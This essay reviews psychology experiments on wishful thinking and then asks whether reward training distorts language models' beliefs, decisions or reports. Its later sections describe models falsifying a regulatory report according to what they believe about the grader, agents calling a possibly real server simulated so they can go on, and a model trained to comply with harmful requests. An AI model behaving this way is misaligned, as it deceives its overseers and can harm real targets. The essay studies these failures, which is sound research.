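The difference between predictions and probabilities makes more sense given that a person's credence may not settle which prediction to make. If half the cards in a pack are marked, a credence of 0.5 gives her no reason to choose "marked" over "unmarked", so if she has to answer, she can let her wish decide without making her answer less likely to be correct. The effect looked largest for such packs, with an odds ratio of 4.26, though the differences between packs were not statistically significant.

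The lack of an effect on probabilities is only limited evidence that wishes don't change belief, because someone who knows that five out of ten cards are marked can answer "50%" by arithmetic, whatever she feels about the next draw. A wish could still influence her credences about elections or illnesses, where she has to estimate the probability herself.

Bets are even harder to interpret. In one card experiment, 62% of participants staked more on wanted cards than on unwanted ones, while 22.5% did the reverse. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people may simply dislike betting against themselves. If someone bets on a card that will cost her money, she wins the bet but loses the other sum when the card turns up, which she may find dull, confusing or unlucky.

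### Guessing in a pleasant direction

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, considered four explanations for why people in the marked-card task so reliably predict the cards they want. The first was that experimenters, who knew which cards were valuable, had asked their questions in a leading way. The second was *biased evaluation*, in which four marked cards in ten might look like more when a mark means money. This should affect people's probability estimates as well as their predictions. The third was a *biased threshold*, in which people judge the odds correctly but need less evidence to predict something they want, so they might predict a wanted card at a credence of 0.4 but not an unwanted one. Windschitl and colleagues preferred the fourth, *biased guessing*, in which people's wishes influence their predictions only when the prediction seems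 to them partly arbitrary.

Their first experiment removed the leading questions. Fifteen students each predicted draws from 30 packs of ten cards. A computer told them privately whether a particular card would win them $1, make no difference or cost them $1, and they earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. They predicted that card 68.7% of the time when they wanted it and 38.0% of the time when they didn't. In packs with five of each kind, the figures were 90% and 23%.

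Even when only four of the ten cards were of the wanted kind, students predicted that kind 47% of the time, compared with 3% for an equally rare kind that was worth nothing. Predicting the rarer kind lowered the expected bonus from 15 cents to 10 and had no effect on which card turned up. Windschitl and colleagues think that people see no contradiction between knowing that a card is less likely and guessing that it will come up this time, because it sometimes does.

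A second experiment compared cards with trivia. Fifteen students did the card task again, and 39 answered questions such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. As before, students might win or lose $1 if a particular answer was true, whichever answer they gave. On the biased-threshold account, wishes should have affected both tasks. On the guessing account, they should have had little effect on the trivia, because someone who had even a slight reason to think the lion was louder would contradict herself by saying "blue whale". The bias nearly disappeared in the trivia task. It came back in a third experiment, with 30 students, for 12 almost impossible questions, such as whether Paris established its police force in 1667 or 1676.

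The other two experiments returned to cards and changed the form of the answer. In the fourth, 46 students answered after the experimenter had drawn a card but before anyone had seen it. Some picked one of the two kinds, and the rest moved a marker along a line from "definitely" one kind to "definitely" the other. In the fifth, 44 students used two such lines for every card. They gave a statistical assessment on one and a hunch on the other. The results were as follows:

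| Task and form of answer | Wanted | Neutral | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, first experiment (% predicting) | 68.7 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Cards, second experiment (% predicting) | 66.7 | 54.0 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary trivia, second experiment (% predicting) | 57.9 | 54.0 | 52.3 |
| Near-impossible trivia (% predicting) | 48.3 | 42.5 | 30.8 |
| Card already drawn (% choosing) | 72.3 | 48.2 | 37.7 |
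| Card already drawn (average position on line, 0–100) | 52.8 | 50.2 | 47.8 |
| Statistical assessment (average position on line) | 50.5 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Hunch (average position on line) | 57.3 | 50.3 | 49.1 |

The last two rows come from the same people looking at the same packs. They knew the odds and reported them almost without bias, but when asked which card they leaned towards, they favoured the one they wanted. Biased evaluation can't easily explain this, because a wish that made the desired cards look more numerous should have shifted both answers. A threshold doesn't explain it either, because people can move a marker along a line without crossing one.

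The experiments were small, though, and some of the comparisons are weaker than they appear in the table. The bias was not significantly greater for the near-impossible questions than for the ordinary ones in the same experiment. When students placed a marker after the draw, their answers for wanted and unwanted cards differed by 5 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.08). A real but modest effect on credence could produce that difference. A hunch may also be a kind of belief. On Alston's account, believing something partly consists in a tendency to feel that it is so, and a student with a strong hunch has at least some of that feeling.

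### Estimates without stated odds

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, looked for an effect of people's wishes on their probability estimates in seven experiments, and mostly failed to find one. In the first four, they showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours, and asked for the probability that a random draw would produce a given colour. People did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In the last two of these four experiments, any difference was in the opposite direction.

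Bar-Hillel and Budescu then tested events with no calculable odds. People read stories about two rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made a rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival more likely to win, but readers may not have cared much about an invented contest. When the researchers gave readers a real stake, by promising them a ticket in a $75 lottery if a particular rival won, they found a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations. They found no effect in the final experiment, where people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by 20 points or more in a week. That experiment also offered $20 for the most accurate answers, and participants' comments suggested that the prize may have suppressed an effect.

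Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that a wish may influence which evidence people think of, but not how probable they judge an event to be given that evidence. This would explain why participants showed no bias with beads and grids, where all the evidence was in front of them and they didn't have to search for any.

Other experiments on contests gave mixed results. In two experiments by Price, people divided into arbitrary teams judged who would throw a dart closer to the bull's-eye, and favoured their own side by 3 to 10 percentage points. In an experiment by Klein, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant was better at estimating numbers of dots. Their wishes affected their judgements of the contestants only if they first learned who had won the opening round, which suggests that they needed some evidence to work with.

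Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which participants earned more if their teammate won. Participants were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. The money may have made them concentrate on the teammate and forget that her opponent knew just as much about fast food and just as little about baroque music. If so, a prize can change people's credence in an outcome by directing their attention, and can lower it even when they want the outcome. This also casts some doubt on the positive results, because a prize makes an outcome more conspicuous as well as more desirable.

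### Paying people to be accurate

Participants in these experiments usually had little to lose by indulging a wish. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, made the cost of error part of the test. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price at a later date. In half of the sessions the participants were "Farmers", who were paid more if the later price was high, and in the other half they were "Bakers", who were paid more if it was low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. Both groups had the same charts and task, so ordinary mistakes about price trends should have affected them equally. The price also didn't reflect on anyone's talents, so vanity could not explain a difference between the groups.

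Farmers predicted higher prices than Bakers, and chance would very rarely produce such a gap (*p* < 0.0002). Caution should have had the opposite effect, because a cautious Farmer would predict a lowish price so that she would at least get the bonus if the price turned out to be low.

Mayraz then varied the maximum bonus between £1 and £5. If people trade comfort against accuracy, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's optimal expectations model, they should become less biased when mistakes cost more. With this bonus scheme, the model implied that the bias would be inversely proportional to the maximum bonus, so a bias of 10 at £1 would fall to 2 at £5. The bias did not shrink as the bonus rose, which was inconsistent with the model's prediction (*p* < 0.014) and consistent with a bias that does not depend on the cost of error. It was, however, larger for charts that left the students more uncertain.

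Mayraz found more bias among students who were generally confident and among those who thought that financial prices were predictable. If students had thought the task was hopeless and written down whatever number they hoped for, as the guessing account would suggest, those with the least confidence in their forecasts should have been the most biased. This is some of the better evidence that the wish changed what students believed. It isn't decisive, because people who readily say they are confident may also be more willing to guess.

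*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2022), by Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, tested wishful thinking using fear instead of hope. In four experiments, a total of 1,116 people had to say which of two patterns they had seen. One pattern was harmless, and the other came with a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next few seconds. People's answers did not affect this risk, so they did best by being accurate. Anyone who wished the threat away would tend to miss the threatening pattern and recognise the harmless one, so the researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Someone who got 75% of the harmless patterns right and 65% of the threatening ones would score 10 points.

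| Participants | What they judged | Threat | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, in a laboratory | Which way a briefly flashed striped patch tilted | Mild electric shock | €1 or €20 |
| 221, online | The same | Loss of up to £5 | 10p or £8 |
| 426, online | Which way a series of eight patches mostly tilted | Loss of £1 | 5p or £10 |
| 409, online | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Loss of £1 | 5p or £10 |

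In all four experiments, people were significantly less accurate when the pattern was threatening. The threat switched between the two patterns, so a habit of answering "left" or "red" could not have produced the difference. The bias was greater when the patterns were harder to tell apart. It also varied a lot between people, and some had the opposite bias.

In the first three experiments, larger bonuses did not reduce the bias. They made people try harder, judging by their slower answers and what they said about their concentration, but not answer more accurately. The patch vanished after 150 milliseconds, so people could not look at it for longer. The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, which gave people time to count them. About 40% of participants counted more often when the bonus was high, and in this group accuracy rose and the bias fell. Larger bonuses seem to have helped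 by leading people to collect better evidence, so their wishes had less influence. There was no sign that the bonuses made people treat the evidence they already had more fairly.

The first experiment gives some evidence that these participants were not just guessing in a pleasant direction when they were unsure, the way the students did with their cards. After each judgement, people also stated how likely it was to be correct, from 50% to 100%, and Engelmann and colleagues found similar results for these ratings. Someone who is merely guessing that a patch tilted left should report 50%. Her credence that it tilted left is then 0.5 whichever way she guessed, so guessing alone should not produce these results.

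The experiment also penalized people for exaggerating their confidence. The computer drew a number between 50 and 100. If a person's stated confidence was at least as high as that number, she won the prize if her answer was correct. Otherwise, the number was her percentage chance of winning it. Suppose she had no idea which answer was right but claimed to be 70% sure. If all numbers were equally likely, there would be a 40% chance of drawing one between 50 and 70. In that case, she would have a 50% chance of winning, whereas an honest answer would have given her a 60% chance on average. The exaggeration would therefore cost her an average of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of the prize, or 80 cents out of €20.

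### A head start or a biased reading

Even if a wish makes people more likely to say that a patch tilted left, it could do so at different moments. They might lean left before the patch appears, or they might take in more of whatever favours left once they see it. Psychologists try to separate these possibilities with the *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a quick decision between two answers as follows:

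1. A running total of evidence starts somewhere between two limits, one for each answer.
2. The picture pushes the total towards one limit at some average rate, called the *drift*, while random noise jostles it in both directions.
3. The person gives whichever answer's limit the total reaches first.

Put the limit for the wanted answer at 1 and the limit for the unwanted one at −1. If the total starts at *z*, the drift is *v* and the noise has a standard size of 1, the probability of the wanted answer is

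$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-2v(1+z)}}{1 - e^{-4v}}$$

or (1 + *z*)/2 when the drift is zero. A wish could change *z*, which would give the wanted answer a head start, or it could add something to *v*, which would bias the intake of evidence. Here are the chances of the wanted answer with no bias, with a head start of 0.2, and with 0.2 added to the drift:

| | Ambiguous picture (*v* = 0) | Picture favours the wanted answer (*v* = 1) | Picture favours the unwanted answer (*v* = −1) |
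|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Head start | 60% | 93% | 19% |
| Biased intake | 60% | 92% | 17% |

The two kinds of bias have almost the same effect on the answers. Both also matter most when the picture is ambiguous, so the finding that hard patterns produce more wishful thinking doesn't favour either.

Response times can distinguish a head start from biased intake. With an ambiguous picture and a head start of 0.2, the total often reaches the nearer limit quickly, so about 87% of the fastest eighth of answers would be the wanted one. Among very slow answers, noise would have erased the head start, and the split would be close to even. Biased intake acts throughout the decision, so the wanted answer would make up 60% of fast and slow answers alike. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of each bias a person has by fitting the model to both choices and response times.

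According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2019 study of motivated seeing by Leong and colleagues showed that monetary prizes affect visual perception, and provided neurological evidence about where in the brain the distortion occurs. If prizes change perception itself, at least some of the bias enters with the evidence, before the person chooses an answer. The person may also have a head start toward the answer they want.

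A head start, too, may reflect either a belief or only a readiness to press one button. Someone who believed, before looking, that 60% of the pictures would be of the kind she wanted would have good reason to start closer to the limit for that kind. If hope had produced that belief, this would be wishful thinking in the full sense. The model shows at what stage the bias arose, but not whether it was a belief.

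### Where the bias enters

The results fit together fairly well if wishes have the most influence when the evidence favors no answer, as with evenly divided cards, or is open to interpretation, as with a briefly flashed patch or a price chart that could continue in either direction. When the evidence is complete and easy to read, people's credences mostly follow it, which agrees with Kunda's view that desired conclusions need some justification. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's conclusion needs some qualification, however, because Engelmann's participants were biased about the relevant pattern even though they all had it in front of them. Wishes apparently influence how people read unclear evidence as well as which evidence they recall.

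The evidence therefore suggests that wishes can change beliefs as well as choices. The most consistent evidence of wishful thinking comes from the marked-card task, but it is mostly about guessing. The evidence for an effect on belief comes from fewer studies, chiefly from the forecasts of Mayraz's confident students and the confidence ratings in the shock experiment.

Paying participants for accuracy can't establish whether their wishes changed their beliefs or only their choices. Suppose one participant believes that the patch tilted left because she dreads the alternative, and another has no idea and says "left" because it is the pleasanter guess. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 gives neither a reason to switch, since the first thinks her answer is correct and the second has no reason to think "right" is more likely to win. Only someone who said "left" knowing that the patch had probably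 tilted right would have a reason to switch. A bias that persists when participants are paid for accuracy is therefore unlikely to be deliberate misreporting, but it could be either a wishful belief or a guess that participants chose because it was pleasanter.

Averages can also hide effects on belief. In an experiment Slovic published in 1966, people estimated the probability that a bag held a mixture of chips that would win them money. Some consistently estimated too high and others too low. Wishes may have influenced both groups, if the people who estimated too low were bracing for disappointment. An average over everyone would still show little effect, because the high and low estimates would offset each other.

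The desires in these experiments were mostly for small sums of money, and the most frightening prospect was a mild shock. The woman waiting for her blood test has far more reason to want a particular answer, and her symptoms are more ambiguous than a pack of cards. The card and shock experiments both suggest that ambiguity matters. It is less clear how much the strength of a desire matters. Mayraz ran two sessions with half the usual stakes and found roughly half the bias, but he had too few participants to rule out that the stakes had no effect. In Engelmann's second experiment, larger losses made people more anxious without significantly increasing their wishful thinking.

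## What could count as belief, desire and report in a trained model

Psychologists who study wishful thinking can assume that their participants have beliefs and want to win money, but neither assumption is safe for a language model. Some writers set the problem aside by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", as Chalmers does in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Roughly, a system has these if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. But to ask about wishful thinking, we need a sense of "belief" in which a model could believe one thing and write another, and a sense of "desire" in which a desire could influence that belief without being evidence for it.

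### Belief as an internal representation

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation before producing the next word. A belief might be a pattern in these numbers that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the output. Researchers look for such patterns with a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts from the activations alone whether a claim is true.

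Probes are attractive because they don't rely on what the model writes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered the truth from the activations of models that were lying as instructed or making things up. But a probe can easily pick up the wrong pattern. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes may have detected some property that usually goes with truth, such as being the kind of thing people write.

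Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, so that the same probe works for cities and for arithmetic. The model must also use the representation. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella or a newspaper out into the rain. Researchers could alter the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation was probably guiding its answer.

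This last test matters because a system can carry information without believing it, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out. The clinic's computer holds the patient's test result, but nobody thinks the computer believes she is ill. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the related worry that a representation may not count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably from one prompt to the next. Use is also hard to test, because accurate beliefs help both honest speakers and liars. To recognise when a model is using a belief, researchers need some idea of what its outputs are directed at.

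### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Alston treated belief as a set of tendencies, and on some philosophical accounts having the right tendencies is enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that under such accounts, *language agents*, programs that add memory and planning to a language model, have beliefs and desires. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a file of sentences recording its observations and goals. An agent with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. It is hard to explain those conversations without mentioning the party. Other accounts also require conscious experience. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a system without experiences has no desires.

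Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the behavioural idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, a verbal rating and a series of yes-or-no decisions with different stakes. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's credence, could predict the outputs:

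1. They assumed that a higher credence always makes the corresponding action more likely.
2. They inferred the credence from some of the outputs, such as the probability and the ratings.
3. They used it to predict the decisions they had held back, and then did the reverse.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse, and often changed their decisions when the same stakes were presented as a bet instead of a penalty for error. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

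It is still hard to say whose credence this is. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning text came before. Two runs of the same model can therefore "believe" different things because they happened to reason differently.

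A sceptic can accept all these results and deny that models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the method can't distinguish a model's actual credence from a consistent pretence. A poker player who bluffs consistently also behaves as though he had a single credence, but he doesn't hold it. If training had pushed all 16 outputs in the same direction, the method would recover a single number that described the pretence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, also derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can use past behaviour to predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar settings, which matter most for safety.

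### Taking the words as the belief

The simplest proposal, that a model believes whatever it says, is often a decent guide for capable models, judging by Smolin and Wilder's results, but it fails as a definition. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) notes that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then assert the opposite when it plays Aristotle. If its beliefs were just its statements, it would have changed its mind about astronomy when it took on the role, and it could never say anything insincere.

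Some philosophers doubt that models make statements at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models lack these intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore the idea that a model's text inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the original text, though they think this idea has trouble with cases where models refer to something new. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage us to see models as more human than they are.

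These disputes matter less to a listener than one might expect, because a model's report can be evidence even if the model means nothing by it, just as a barometer reading is evidence of rain. But to tell whether training has distorted the model's reports, the listener needs to compare them with something else, either an internal representation or a wider range of behaviour.

### What could play the part of desire

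In Smallville, an agent's desires were sentences that anyone could read, but nobody writes down the desires of a model trained with reward, if it has any. At least three things might play the role of desires for such a model.

One is a *learned goal*, an internal state that directs the model's actions towards an outcome based on its beliefs. The best sign of a goal is that behaviour changes when beliefs about how to reach it change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports such a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers gave the model different beliefs about how its work would be graded, then put it in a situation where it could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report. A version from early in training behaved much the same whatever it believed about the grader, but a later version's willingness to lie depended heavily on that belief.

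Evidence that models have preferences isn't always evidence that they have goals. A person who always picks tea over coffee in a questionnaire, but won't cross the room for it, has only a weak desire for tea. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a range of recent models whose measured preferences did not work as incentives, although the researchers did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

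Another candidate is a *habit* that reward has strengthened. A clerk might write "no problems found" at the foot of every form because forms with that line have always gone through. He may no longer want anything from writing it. Habit is the simpler explanation, and reward produces habits because it makes some outputs more likely. But a habit should persist when the output is no longer rewarded, and it should not depend on who is grading. The later version of o3 is hard to explain this way, unless it had learned a separate habit for each kind of grader.

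The influence may also come from *human motivated reasoning copied from text*. Developers first train a model to predict what people write, and people who want to finish a job often write down a reason why it is fine to go on. A model that imitates them well should imitate this too. The bias would then belong to the character in the text, and the model itself would need no stake in the outcome. But people also write careful audits and warnings against wishful thinking, so we can't tell from imitation alone which kind of reasoning a model will produce in a given case. If imitation is the source, some bias should appear before any training with reward, which researchers can check by comparing a model before and after that training.

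### Where reward can act

Suppose a model is working on a server, and its evidence supports a credence of 0.4 that the server is real and belongs to somebody. A careful model would stop. Training could have made a difference to the representation, to the decision or to the report:

| Where reward has acted | Internal credence that the server is real | Action | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.4 | Stops | "It may be real" |
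| On the representation | 0.005 | Proceeds | "It is simulated" |
| On the decision | 0.4 | Proceeds | "It may be real" |
| On the report | 0.4 | Stops | "It is simulated" |
| On the decision and the report | 0.4 | Proceeds | "It is simulated" |

Only a change to the model's credence, its representation of how likely something is, would resemble wishful thinking. But a model with a distorted credence would do and say exactly the same things as one whose credence stayed accurate while its decision and report both changed.

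The clearest evidence so far concerns reports. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the information it had, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training with rewards based on user satisfaction. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, which suggested that the accuracy of its beliefs had not fallen as much. Those answers are also outputs, so they are an imperfect check. *Honesty Is a Race* avoids this problem by using a probe fitted before training and then left unchanged. After reward had led models to return the same verdict every time, the probe could still detect evidence of the truth in their activations.

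When reward depends on results, it can affect a model's decisions. A correct guess gets full reward, so a model may learn to answer before it has grounds to. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) addresses this by having models write down a belief before each action. In one of the training methods it compares, a second model checks the written belief against the newest observation and the true state of the game, while only the final result determines the reward for deciding to answer. The paper's proposed method rewards fit with the evidence rather than with the truth, so a lucky guess gets no extra reward for being correct.

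There is less evidence that reward changes the representation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations stayed much the same through the later stages of training. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts, examples and ordinary fine-tuning could make a model speak as a historical character with little change in what it represented as true. But one kind of training, known for spreading bad behaviour well beyond the examples used, caused a large, broad shift in this. So training can change representations of truth, but this isn't evidence that reward for finishing tasks changes them.

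The three places are also less separate than they appear in the table. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model's stated reasons for its actions matched its internal state best after it had written out its reasoning, with no comparable match beforehand. The model seems to have constructed its reasons as it wrote. Smolin and Wilder found that earlier reasoning influences later probabilities, so a sentence that reward has made more likely could change what the model believes later in that run.

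### Making a statement is a decision

A builder who wants a contract has a credence of 0.6 that he can finish by Friday. The customer asks whether he can, and he says yes. His credence may follow the evidence perfectly, but saying yes is an action, and the split between belief and decision allows his desires to guide his actions. So if he did wrong, he broke a separate rule about honesty. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, makes the general point that people ask and answer questions for reasons.

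Paying for accuracy doesn't always solve the problem. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed. Her credence that he will recover is 0.1. She would much rather have extra money if he recovers and they can spend it together, and in the example a dollar is then worth 81 times as much to her. An economist asks for her probability *r* of recovery, and pays her according to a standard rule that takes off more money the further *r* is from what happens. With her values, she chooses *r* to maximise

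$$0.1 \times 81 \times \left(1-(1-r)^2\right) + 0.9 \times 1 \times \left(1-r^2\right)$$

which is highest at *r* = 0.9. Anyone who read her answer as her credence would diagnose an extreme case of wishful thinking, when in fact she is only arranging to be paid in the circumstances where she would enjoy the money. Tsakas suspects that this problem affects a good deal of research on motivated beliefs.

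A model's statements and its commands to a computer are both outputs, and training can make either more likely. So even a model with accurate credences might write that a server is simulated because training rewarded such sentences, just as the builder said yes.

### Reinforcement in the wrong place

Reward may also explain how wishes get into beliefs. *Reinforcement learning* means repeating what has led to good results and avoiding what has led to bad ones. The blog post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this works well for actions and badly for perception. Someone mauled by a lion should learn to avoid lion country. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if the visual system learned from that in the same way, it would stop recognising lions. The brain therefore has to keep reinforcement away from much of perception. The post speculates that this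 separation is incomplete for newer tasks, such as doing taxes or judging a political programme. A person who dreads a tax bill may learn not to open the file, even though he can't train himself to believe he has paid it.

An older post, *Backchaining causes wishful thinking*, gives a more specific mechanism under the slogan "Believing is an action". A person plans by working backwards from a goal, looking for a step that would make the next one possible. She doesn't need to search for everything that could go wrong, because most simple actions succeed. If she builds an argument in the same way, she will look for claims that lead to the conclusion she wants and stop when each seems plausible. If she has a credence of 0.6 in each of five independent claims, the probability that all five are true is only about 0.08, but the method has no step that would show her this.

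A reader's comment on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes the error as adjusting the wrong probability. A man playing a video game late at night wants to keep playing and also wants to be fresh tomorrow. When he works back from the outcome he prefers, he should adjust only the probability of his own actions. If his brain also adjusts the probability of being tired after a late night, he will conclude that he can stay up and be fine. His desire has then changed a probability that, under expected utility theory, should come from the evidence.

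These are conjectures, supported by examples rather than experiments. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* favors another explanation, in which a short-sighted planner in the brain tricks a more recent, long-range one. Another reader objects that gamblers overestimate their chances with no obvious short-term gain, unless the gain is the pleasure of the belief itself.

The idea applies fairly directly to language models, because their reasoning is text and training rewards text. Suppose that in some practice runs a model writes "this server is part of the exercise" and carries on, and in others it writes "this server may belong to someone" and stops. If carrying on earns more reward, training will tend to make the first sentence more likely, along with the actions that followed it. Nothing automatically separates the sentences that describe the world from the ones that plan what to do. False descriptions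 often lead to failure, as with the lion, and this limits the damage, except where a mistake doesn't reduce the reward in training.

If every server in training really was part of the exercise, the sentence was true each time, and the model may simply have learned what its surroundings were usually like. Outside training, it would then make the same mistake as a model with a reinforced habit, without having anything resembling a wish.

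### Why one choice cannot separate belief from desire

It is tempting to skip the words and infer the credence from what the model does. But an expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and a choice depends only on the products. Economists know this as the problem of *state-dependent utility*, because it arises whenever the same thing may be worth more to someone in one state of the world than in another. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets it out as follows. Let *p*(*s*) be a person's credence in each state *s*, and *u* the utility of what an option *f* gives her there. For any other credences *q*, as long as neither set contains a zero,

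$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

Someone with credences *q* and the rescaled utilities in the square brackets would therefore make all the same choices. Suppose a woman is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it stays dry. Her credence in rain may be 1/2, or it may be 1/3 if she values the prize twice as much in the rain. Leonard Savage, who founded much of this theory, conceded in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Tsakas notes that some theorists saw no problem, because both descriptions predict the same choices among options. That doesn't help somebody who needs the credence for another purpose, such as deciding whether to believe what the person says.

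For an agent working on a target that may be real, let *g* be the value of finishing the task, *h* the cost of harming a real target, and *p* the agent's credence that it is real. The agent proceeds if

$$g > p \times h$$

If *g* is 1, an agent with *p* = 0.005 and *h* = 100 proceeds, because the expected harm is only 0.5. An agent with *p* = 0.005 and *h* = 2 also proceeds, with an expected harm of 0.01. An observer couldn't tell from these choices which agent cares more about the harm. The difference appears when the evidence changes. The table adds a third agent, which cares as much about harm as the first but whose credence ignores the evidence. The expected harm is in brackets.

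| Agent | Evidence supports 0.005 | Evidence supports 0.4 | Evidence supports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 100, credence follows the evidence | Proceeds (0.5) | Stops (40) | Stops (90) |
| *h* = 2, credence follows the evidence | Proceeds (0.01) | Proceeds (0.8) | Stops (1.8) |
| *h* = 100, credence stays at 0.005 | Proceeds (0.5) | Proceeds (0.5) | Proceeds (0.5) |

At 0.4, the careful agent stops. The other two carry on, one because it cares little about harm and the other because it doesn't believe there will be any. Telling those two apart takes stronger evidence.

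A milder bias is harder to detect. An agent with *h* = 100 might have a credence that is always a fiftieth of what the evidence supports. When the evidence supports 0.4, its credence is 0.008 and its expected harm is 0.8, the same as for the accurate agent with *h* = 2. The two agents' expected harms match at every level of evidence, so experimenters also need a measurement that *h* doesn't affect.

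Tsakas's solution is to ask about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial with an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.3. An economist asks her how likely it is that he had the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. Her answers should be

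$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.3} = 0.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.9}{0.9+0.7} \approx 0.56$$

Only the pair 0.1 and 0.3 gives both answers, so the economist can calculate her original credence from them. Since each question holds fixed whether he recovers, she has no reason to distort her answer. The method assumes that she follows Bayes' rule, which a wishful thinker may not do, though Tsakas thinks researchers could correct for this with more data. A warning from either a reliable or a faulty monitor could replace the drug, and would be easier to use with a model.

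Experimenters can also set the utilities themselves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour can reveal its picture of the world if its utility is known, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering that picture by giving a capable agent many different goals. Smolin and Wilder similarly stated in some of their prompts how bad each error would be. This shows how a model acts when it is told how bad an error is, but not how much weight it gives to harming a real target when nobody has told it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that paying a model to reveal its credence doesn't help if the model can't receive the money or has no use for it.

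Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) showed that choices can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if researchers observe those choices under two amounts of information, one strictly greater than the other. Similarly, if a model has attacked a target it called simulated, experimenters must vary the evidence that the target is real, keep the task the same, and see whether the model's actions and statements change.

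## Experiments on what language models say about tests and about themselves

Researchers have changed what training rewards, put hints in questions, or asked models in different words whether a conversation was a test. They have rarely varied the evidence that a target is real. Some of these experiments record only what a model writes, while others also record its actions or activations, which can reveal more about whether a fault lies in the belief, the decision or the report.

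### Reasons that follow the reward

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model to behave in one way and then told it to do the opposite. The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one version, training rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as a request for advice on robbing a bank. In four others, training rewarded it for recommending one side of a choice, either between a safe option and a gamble or between a prize now and a larger prize later. Each round of training worked as follows:

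1. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, with its reasoning first and its answer after.
2. A scorer rated them. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated compliance from 1 to 10. For the choices, the rewarded recommendation scored 1 and anything else scored 0.
3. Training made responses like the best one more likely and responses like the worst one less likely.

The reward did not target the reasoning, except to penalise bad formatting. After up to ten rounds, Howe and Carroll gave the model principles that conflicted with its training. For example, they instructed a model trained to recommend the immediate prize to favour long-term benefit.

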